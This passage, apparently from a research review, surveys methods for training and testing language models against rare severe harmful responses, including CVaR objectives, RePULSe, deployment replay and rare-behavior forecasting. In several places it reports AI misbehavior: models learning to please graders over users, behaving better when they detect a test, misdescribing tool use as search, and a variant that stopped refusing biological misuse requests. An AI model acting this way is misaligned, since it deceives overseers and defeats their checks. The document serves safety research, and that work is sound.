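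Two other studies found that the best difficulty to emphasize changes during training. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, multiplied GRPO's advantages by 0.5/√p to favor hard problems, or by 0.5/√(1−p) to favor easy ones, where p is the share of correct responses in the group. The model learned faster early in training when easy problems were favored, but favoring hard ones worked better later. Favoring hard problems gave the best results on a difficult competition test, and favoring easy ones was slightly better on two easier tests.

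Li and colleagues trained one small model on their five bands in order, from easy to hard. Its accuracy reached 65.9% after the fourth band, where two to four of eight responses were correct, and fell to 64.1% after the fifth. Training that stayed in the medium band gave 64.5%, and ordinary GRPO without a filter gave 64.4%. The fourth band gave the highest accuracy and the fifth the lowest in all three training runs, but the average differences are under two points. The hardest band always came last, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of its difficulty from that of additional training.

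### Why a rare harmful response counts as easy

In these studies, a hard prompt is one that the model rarely gets right. The model gets the nerve-agent request right 999 times in 1,000, so by every definition above it is among the easiest prompts in the dataset. A team that followed the advice to train on hard examples would drop it.

The advice makes sense for math. If a model already solves a type of problem 99.9% of the time, more training can raise its accuracy on that type by at most 0.1 percentage points, and one wrong answer to a grade-school problem does little damage. In safety training, however, a single set of working nerve-agent instructions could do more harm than all the other failures in the dataset.

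For a group with seven safe responses and one harmful one (p = 7/8), Yu and colleagues' rule for favoring hard problems would multiply the update by 0.53, and their rule for favoring easy problems would multiply it by 1.41. A safety team that wants more emphasis on rare harmful responses should therefore use the "easy" rule, although neither rule changes the update for a group whose responses all get the same reward.

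GRPO makes an update of the same size whether one response in eight is good or one in eight is bad. Very rare successes and very rare failures therefore pose the same sampling problem, and solutions for the first may also work for the second. The 2026 paper on sample difficulty rewrites very hard math problems to make success more likely. In safety training, a developer could reword a request to make failure more likely. If an adversarial rewording raised the failure rate from 0.1% to 20%, the share of silent groups, in which all eight responses get the same reward, would drop from 99.2% to 17%. Training on the reworded prompt might not fix the failure on the original, so the developer would have to test both.

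### Training on the worst responses in a batch

Another approach optimizes the average reward over the worst outcomes, called conditional value at risk (CVaR), instead of the average over all outcomes. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) added this objective to RLHF. At each step, the model responds to a batch of prompts and a fixed reward model scores the responses. Training then uses only the lowest-scoring fraction α of the batch.

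The full method trains on the entire batch at first and gradually narrows to the worst responses, because a model trained only on those from the start may never learn what a good response looks like. For the same reason, Chaudhary and colleagues started from a model they had already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text.

Risk-averse RLHF was tested mainly on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In one task, the model continued movie reviews and was rewarded for positive sentiment. On the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 for the original GPT-2, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse RLHF. The standard deviation over three training runs was 0.37 for ordinary RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version, so the gain is uncertain. The risk-averse version also beat ordinary RLHF on the worst prompts in two toxicity tasks, and in a single run with GPT-J,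 a model with 6 billion parameters, the score rose from −1.51 to −1.11.

The gains came with drawbacks. GPT-2's perplexity on positive reviews, a measure of how poorly it predicts them, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. During training, the average return, which subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model, was lower than with ordinary RLHF. A smaller α generally raised both rewards and perplexity.

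These experiments use difficult prompts, such as reviews that open with an insult, and the reported values of α are between 0.2 and 0.4. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about rare harmful responses to prompts that the model usually handles. CVaR can select only from responses the model has written, so it would miss the nerve-agent failure for the same reason GRPO does. It also discards most of each batch; at α = 0.01, training would use one response in a hundred.

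### Sampling harmful responses on purpose

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, attack the sampling problem directly. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model to write the responses that the main model should avoid. The second model aims at the distribution

$$\text{target}(y|x) \propto \pi(y|x)\,e^{-b\,r(x,y)}$$

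where π is the main model's probability for response y to prompt x, r is the reward and b is a positive constant. The exponential factor favors low-reward responses, and π keeps the search on responses that the main model might really give.

Suppose refusals of the nerve-agent request have a reward of 5, the harmful response has a reward of −5, and b is 1. The exponential factor is then e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as large for the harmful response as for a refusal. A second model that matched the target would therefore produce the harmful response 96% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the main model.

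Each training step has two parts. One is an ordinary reinforcement-learning update on the main model's own responses, which maintains the average reward. The other makes the main model less likely to produce the second model's responses, which are first reweighted to match the target more closely. The second model keeps learning because the main model's remaining failures change as it improves.

Zhao and colleagues first tried this on a single prompt, "This man is a", with two-token responses, which let them compute the total probability of swear words almost exactly. With ordinary reinforcement learning, that probability fell quickly and then nearly stopped falling. With RePULSe, it kept falling and ended much lower, with about the same average reward.

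The researchers then trained models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. At the same average return, models trained with RePULSe gave fewer very low-scoring responses than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. This advantage was clearest where bad responses were already rare. It held even though RePULSe made only half as many updates to the main model. Every method got the same number of samples, and half of RePULSe's went to the second model. RePULSe did worse when it drew its low-reward responses from the main model instead of training a second one.

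Settings that pushed harder against bad responses still generally lowered the average return. When Zhao and colleagues weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, training took longer to converge, and ordinary methods with twice as many passes through the data did much better than RePULSe. The researchers also scored bad responses with the same reward model they used in training.

The largest open question for severe harms is how the second model would learn. Zhao and colleagues expect the method to have more trouble when the starting model rarely produces bad responses, because the second model then has little to learn from. A frontier model that already refuses nearly every nerve-agent request is such a starting model. Starting the second model from a version without safety training might avoid this problem. The second model would also be dangerous if somebody stole it, since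 it is meant to produce the worst responses that the main model could give.

### Constraining the whole distribution of harm

Safe RLHF, an earlier method, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It then maximizes helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a limit. Because the limit applies to the average, many very safe responses can offset a few terrible ones, much as the average in the phishing example hid the rise in nerve-agent failures.

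Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the average with a comparison of entire distributions. They sort the costs of the trained model's responses and those of the starting model's, then compare them quantile by quantile (the median with the median, the worst 1% with the worst 1%). Their method, RAD, requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\;Q_{\text{start}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

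where Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, w(q) is the weight on that quantile and κ is the required improvement. Equal weights treat all quantiles alike, and CVaR weights count only the most harmful ones.

RAD was tested on Qwen2.5-3B with seven choices of weights and three training runs for each. The cost model classified 55% of responses as safe after ordinary fine-tuning and 93% after Safe RLHF. RAD reached 97% with CVaR weights and 94–96% with four other choices that put more weight on the harmful end of the distribution. It reached 92% with equal weights and 88% with all the weight near a single quantile. Comparing distributions therefore beat Safe RLHF only with some choices of weights.

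The version with CVaR weights had lower costs in the harmful tail than Safe RLHF, but its average cost was higher and its responses received lower helpfulness scores from the reward model. Three of the other versions that favor the tail roughly matched Safe RLHF on helpfulness.

The gains were smaller with a different judge and different prompts. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini preferred the CVaR version to Safe RLHF 28.6% of the time, preferred Safe RLHF 24.9% of the time and called the rest ties. That difference is well within the variation between training runs. The version that did best, with 30.4% wins and 20.7% losses, gives gradually more weight to more harmful responses.

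Another weakness of RAD's constraint is that it adds up the reductions in cost across quantiles but ignores the increases. With equal weights and the κ of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used, a model could lower the cost by 11 in 99% of cases and raise it by any amount in the worst 1%. The total would be 10.9, which still satisfies the constraint. They acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if the increases vanish, and report that the increases typically approach zero near the end of training. A developer could add a separate limit on increases at the harmful end of the distribution.

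### One model with an adjustable level of caution

The methods described so far fix the degree of caution during training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train a single model that takes α as an input, so that a developer can later choose a small α for medical advice and a larger one for creative writing. Each training step draws a value of α at random. A small network predicts the score below which the worst fraction α of responses to the prompt will fall, and responses that score below this threshold count up to 1/α times as much.

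The paper also compares models trained at fixed levels, using the method from Chaudhary and colleagues. The table gives the average score for Pythia-70M, a very small model, on the worst 20% of outcomes, then on the worst 80%. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Trained on worst 10% | Trained on worst 90% | Adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 8.48 / 9.14 | 5.57 / 8.74 | 8.54 / 9.19 |
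| Positive movie reviews | 0.66 / 0.79 | 0.29 / 0.89 | 0.67 / 0.90 |
| Avoiding toxicity | −0.105 / −0.086 | −0.292 / −0.094 | −0.105 / −0.083 |

Training on the worst tenth greatly improved the worst outcomes in all three tasks. On movie reviews, it lowered the broader score from 0.89 to 0.79, though the results varied so much between runs that this drop is uncertain. On the other two tasks, the broader score improved slightly, so emphasizing the worst outcomes does not always lower the average.

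The objective in this paper ranks the responses to each prompt separately. This suits rare responses better than pooling responses across prompts, because the hardest prompts can fill the entire tail of the pool. But the smallest α in the training grid is 0.1, and for the nerve-agent request, the worst tenth of responses would be 1% harmful and 99% refusals. Isolating the harmful response would require an α of about 0.001, and estimating the worst thousandth of responses to one prompt takes thousands of samples.

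### Errors in the tail

Emphasizing the worst outcomes also magnifies errors in the feedback, because CVaR can give a response up to 1/α times its usual weight, or 1,000 times at α = 0.001. Ni and Lai point out that a wrong comparison distorts the estimated rewards, and the distorted rewards then change which outcomes fall in the tail. Their analysis assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features, which may not be true of a language model's reward.

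Even a judge with a low error rate can fill the tail with safe responses. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of safe responses at random. Among 3,000 responses to the nerve-agent request, it would flag about 30 refusals and, if it caught them all, three harmful responses. If an objective focused on the flagged responses, about ten-elevenths of what it discouraged would be good refusals. GRPO has the same problem, since 7.7% of groups of eight responses would contain a wrongly flagged refusal and only 0.8% would contain a harmful response.

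In this example, a person would have to read only 33 responses to separate the two. A second judge could do the first pass if it made different mistakes from the original judge. Either check should come before training on the tail, because a small α gives the remaining errors a lot of weight.

### Learning to please the grader

A more basic objection applies even when every flagged response is truly harmful. Training penalizes the failures that a judge detects, so a model can avoid the penalty either by becoming safer or by producing only the harms that the judge misses. The more a developer trains on detected failures, the more chances the model gets to learn what the judge detects. Liu and colleagues warn that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can produce superficial improvements.

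Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research tested whether reinforcement learning makes models favor their graders (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

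A partial check is to score the trained model with a judge not used in training. Liu and colleagues used Gemma 4, a general-purpose language model from Google, to rate the safety of each response from 0 to 10. On the harm task, the original Pythia-70M won 0.0% of its comparisons with the adjustable model, so the improvement also appeared in scores not used in training. But a second automated judge may make the same mistakes as the first, and a model as small as Pythia-70M may be too weak to exploit a judge in subtle ways.

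That check also does not show whether emphasizing detected failures makes the problem worse. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a more capable model with the same judge, one mostly on prompts the model fails and the other on a random mix. People would then check both copies for harms the judge misses.

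## Testing whether a better average hides a worse tail

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 harmful prompts before and after a round of safety training, and ten of the prompts are severe. The model responds to each prompt once. The figures below are invented.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on 9,990 ordinary prompts | 1% | 0.5% |
| Failure rate on ten severe prompts | 5% | 50% |
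| Average failure rate | 1.00% | 0.55% |
| Expected ordinary failures | 99.9 | 49.95 |
| Expected severe failures | 0.5 | 5 |

Training cuts the average failure rate by nearly half but raises the expected number of severe failures tenfold. It removes about 50 ordinary failures and adds 4.5 severe ones, so the model does more harm than before if a severe failure is more than about 11 times as bad as an ordinary one.

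A random spot check would probably miss the problem. If a tester picks 500 prompts at random, there is about a 60% chance that the sample includes none of the ten severe ones. Even if it includes one, the model may refuse it, so the chance of seeing no severe failure is about 78%. A sample of 500 is also too small to measure the average well. Training lowers the expected number of failures in the sample from 5.0 to 2.7, but tests before and after training would show no improvement about a quarter of the time.

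If the tester instead sends each of the ten severe prompts once, the trained model will fail at least one of them 99.9% of the time. These ten responses are more useful than 500 responses to random prompts, but the tester has to know which prompts are severe.

### How much of this has happened

Arithmetic shows that training could lower the average failure rate while making severe failures ten times as common. Researchers have observed only parts of this pattern in trained models.

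Average performance and performance on a subgroup can move in opposite directions. Sagawa and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on large parameters raised image classifiers' average accuracy but lowered their worst-group accuracy. In one of Gupta and colleagues' control runs, attack success fell on jailbreaks but rose on unambiguously harmful requests.

This has also happened in a released model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model's safety report, compares the fast version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o. The newer model did significantly better on violent and nonviolent illicit requests, but significantly worse on threatening hate and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers read the sexually exploitative responses and judged them low in severity. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the choice of training emphasis may have had nothing to do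 with these results.

The closest case involving a severe harm is in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, which tests models for biological misuse, turned off the model's external filters and gave it a specialist set of harmful requests. Earlier models had refused such requests in this setup, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the set. Variants with the full production safeguards refused the requests throughout.

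This is good evidence that refusals can nearly disappear in one severe area between versions of a frontier model. It does not show that the average improved at the same time, or that training on failed cases caused the drop.

A better average often does come with a better tail. For example, when Kumar and colleagues trained on easy pairs first, failure rates fell by about the same proportion in thinly covered harm categories as in the rest. A developer still has to test the tail to know whether it improved.

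### Report results by type of harm and severity

Breaking results down by type of harm helps, but it can fail if one category mixes mild and severe requests, so the severe ones need their own row. Suppose the ten severe prompts belong to a category of 1,000. With the failure rates in the example, the category's average falls from 1.04% to 1.00%, so even the breakdown shows a slight improvement.

A row with few prompts also needs an error range. If a model responds safely to ten severe prompts once each, the result rules out only average failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. Reporting many rows can also produce false alarms. With 20 categories and the usual 5% threshold for significance, about one will show a significant change by chance, so the developer should retest any category that seems to have worsened.

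The choice between handled and failed cases also arises in testing. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI called its standard test of harmful requests saturated, because recent models scored almost perfectly and the test no longer registered small changes, and introduced a harder set with longer conversations in several languages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the current version focuses on cases where existing models did not yet respond ideally. OpenAI warns that error rates on this set do not represent ordinary use.

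A test built from failed cases is good for measuring progress on known weaknesses, but it can't detect new failures on prompts that models used to handle. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed prompts from a jailbreak test if all its models, including the older GPT-4o, had consistently responded to them safely. This makes scores on the remaining prompts easier to compare, but the test won't show whether a later model starts failing on the removed ones.

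Developers should therefore keep running saturated tests even after they stop publishing the scores. A test on which every model scores 99.9% is useless for ranking models, but a drop to 98% would be an important warning. OpenAI similarly checks that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing.

### Sample each prompt repeatedly

With 20 responses to each of the ten severe prompts, or only 200 per model, a tester would expect 10 failures before training and 100 after, which is an unmistakable difference. If the failure rates were instead 0.1% before and 1% after, the same test would produce an average of 0.2 and 2 failures, which are hard to tell apart. With 300 responses per prompt, the expected numbers would be 3 and 30.

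*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) compared short and long tests of four models on about 225 prompts. The short test used three responses per prompt, and 81.7% of model-prompt pairs showed no failures. The long test used 20 to 100 responses per prompt, depending on how much randomness the sampling allowed. Models with similar scores on the short test had failure rates on the long test that differed by up to a factor of two, though the two tests also used different scoring.

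Broadwater concludes that short tests underestimate risk. The later experiment by Broadwater and Broadwater showed that this is true of individual prompts but not of averages, so a developer who wants only the average can test more prompts instead of repeating the same ones.

Most failure-rate estimates in Broadwater's study stabilized after 20 to 50 responses, which is enough for prompts that fail fairly often but not for rare failures.

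Repeated sampling can also reveal differences between models that look alike on a short test. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 were 0.6 points apart when each always chose its most likely next token. After 10,000 samples per request, Phi-4 had answered 27.1% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Llama 74.0%.

### Replay real conversations

Testers choose the prompts in these tests, so the results do not show how often users will encounter each failure. OpenAI now estimates this by replaying conversations, a method that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call deployment simulation:

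1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Have a judge label the responses. The share with each kind of misbehavior is the forecast for the new model.

After release, the researchers run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates. Williams and colleagues did this for 20 kinds of misbehavior, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5 series releases.

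When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time for harmful content. OpenAI's challenging prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave, predicted it correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance. These percentages come from fewer than 30 comparisons, but they are a good reason not to treat a test built from failed cases as a measure of the average.

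Replay is less accurate at predicting exact rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with occasional errors roughly ten times larger. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay setup and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

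A much simpler forecast is that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replay beat this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Replay is most useful where rates have changed, but the developer does not know beforehand which ones will change.

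A model is also less likely to detect that a replayed conversation is a test than it is with a traditional evaluation. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of replayed ones, and nearly all of those from traditional evaluations as tests. This matters because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would with real users.

OpenAI has used these forecasts in its system cards. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy even without other safeguards, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. It also used replay to forecast changes in harmful content for GPT-5.6.

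Replay would catch the tenfold rise in the worked example if those 10,000 prompts were typical of real use. Severe failures would rise from one in 20,000 responses to one in 2,000, so a replay of a million conversations would contain about 50 failures before training and 500 after. But severe requests are probably much rarer than one in 1,000 in real use. If they make up one message in a million and the model fails half of them, the failure rate over all messages is one in two million. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

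Outside researchers can replay public conversations instead. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times larger for misbehavior involving tools and long tasks, which are uncommon in those older chats.

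### Forecast the worst prompts

For rarer failures, a developer can extrapolate from the worst prompts in a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt draws a particular behavior its elicitation probability. When the behavior is a harmful response, this is the prompt's failure rate, p. Their method forecasts p for the worst prompt among n, where n is much larger than the number of prompts tested:

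1. Estimate p for every test prompt and convert it to a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share of test prompts that score at least as high.
3. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score and fit a straight line with slope a and intercept b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, and convert the score there back into a failure rate.

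The line in the third step has the equation

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,s + b \quad\text{so}\quad -\ln p = C\,n^{-k}$$

where C = e^(b/a) and k = −1/a. The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one that is straight on this plot.

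Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a failure rate p of 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has a failure rate of 0.1%. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. Each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies it by 0.75, so the worst prompt in 10,000 should fail about 0.6% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 requests for each. Most of their tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, because a model can compute that without writing any responses. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size, forecast size and model, 72% of forecasts were that close.

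The average error across all these combinations was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by less than one power of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. But the probability of one exact answer can be extremely small, so an error of that size may make little practical difference.

A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku is closer to what a developer would do. The researchers sampled 100 or 500 responses to each of 10,000 requests and counted those that contained a keyword suggesting harmful content. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and were right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. Keywords are a rough sign of harm, so these counts only approximate failure rates.

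The forecasts tended to be too high. In the main test of the worst request, they were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but it could lead a developer to waste effort on a failure that is rarer than predicted.

Forecasts can be far too low if the test contains none of the worst kind of prompt. In the worked example, a random test of 500 prompts has about a 60% chance of containing no severe ones. If it contains none, the ten highest scores all come from prompts that fail 0.5% of the time, and the forecast for the worst of 10,000 prompts is about 0.5%, although the true rate is 50%. A developer can avoid this by making a separate forecast for each severe type of harm, using only prompts of that type.

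The method also assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts, but attackers change their prompts in response to the model. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the number of prompts they tested, so a forecast for billions of queries relies on the line staying straight well beyond that range.

### Estimate the rate of rare responses

Forecasting needs a failure rate for each test prompt, and measuring a rate of one in 10,000 by ordinary sampling takes tens of thousands of responses. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling. They make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful responses much more often, sample from the copy, and then correct for the alteration. The estimated failure rate for a prompt x is

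$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(y_i|x)}{q(y_i|x)}\,h(y_i)$$

where k is the number of responses, π is the original model's probability for response y_i, q is the copy's probability for the same response, and h is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is not.

Suppose the original model responds harmfully once in 10,000 tries and the copy does so half the time. In the simplest case, every harmful response is 5,000 times as likely under the copy, so each one counts as 1/5,000. A sample of 500 responses from the copy would contain about 250 harmful ones, which add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's rate. A sample of 500 responses from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones.

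A copy that is too different from the original model makes the estimate unstable, because a few responses can have huge weights. To prevent this, Angell and colleagues blend the copy's predictions with the original model's, or let the original model finish a response that the copy has started. They choose the settings using a tenth of the prompts.

Their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and they report estimating failure rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 responses. The evidence is weakest for failures that rare. They checked against 10,000 ordinary responses per prompt, which would contain only one such failure on average, and they left out prompts with no failures in the ordinary sample.

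Importance sampling can miss a kind of harmful response that the copy rarely writes. If the original model has two ways of giving a harmful answer and the copy uses only one, most estimates will be too low. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which most outside testers do not have. Angell and colleagues tested it on small models that do not write out their reasoning, and on single requests rather than long conversations.

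They also used it to measure how much the wording of a request matters. Another language model rewrote each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to make them more effective. For a request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure rate was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rewrites. A low failure rate on one wording is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond when the next user words the same request differently, so the test should include several versions of each severe request.

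Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the worst failure rates among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. The split was random, so versions of the same request probably ended up in both groups, which would make prediction easier than for new requests.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe a related method that searches for rare prompts instead of rare responses and needs no access to the model's weights. They approach a severe behavior in stages, for example by finding the worst 10% of prompts, then looking near those for the worst 10% of that group. Four such stages reach behavior with a probability of one in 10,000. So far they have applied the method to overlong and repetitive responses, not harmful ones. Because their prompts come from an artificial distribution,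 the probabilities are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often real users would see the behavior.

### Test on fresh attacks

The Redwood and GAIRAT results showed that ordinary tests and familiar attacks can both be misleading. A developer should therefore test with attacks that were not used in training, preferably created by people or programs that were not involved in it either.

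The GPT-6 Astra system card describes two such tests. One uses a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them from an automated attacker whose prompts OpenAI kept out of the training data. The other uses attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns and differ substantially from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models on both. The prompts in the fixed set were designed to break earlier models, which puts those models at a disadvantage in that comparison.

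The model passes the adaptive test only if it never gives harmful help in n attempts, a much stricter standard than an average. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hide malicious instructions in outside content such as web pages, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If each attack independently has a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. For severe harms, developers should also report how many attempts the testers made and how long they spent.

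### Measure over-refusal beside safety

Training could eliminate the ten severe failures in the worked example by making the model refuse every request on the same topics. OpenAI checks for this by plotting how often a model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on both than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

An average can hide over-refusal just as it can hide severe failures. Suppose 1% of a test's harmless prompts are about infectious diseases, and a developer fixes a severe failure in biology by making the model refuse every prompt on that topic. The overall refusal rate rises by at most one percentage point, but the model can no longer help doctors and researchers who work on those diseases. Developers should therefore measure the refusal rate separately for each category of severe failure, using harmless prompts on closely related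 topics.

To compare two training methods fairly, a developer can adjust the mix of harmful and harmless training examples until both models refuse about the same share of harmless prompts, then compare how often each model fails severely.
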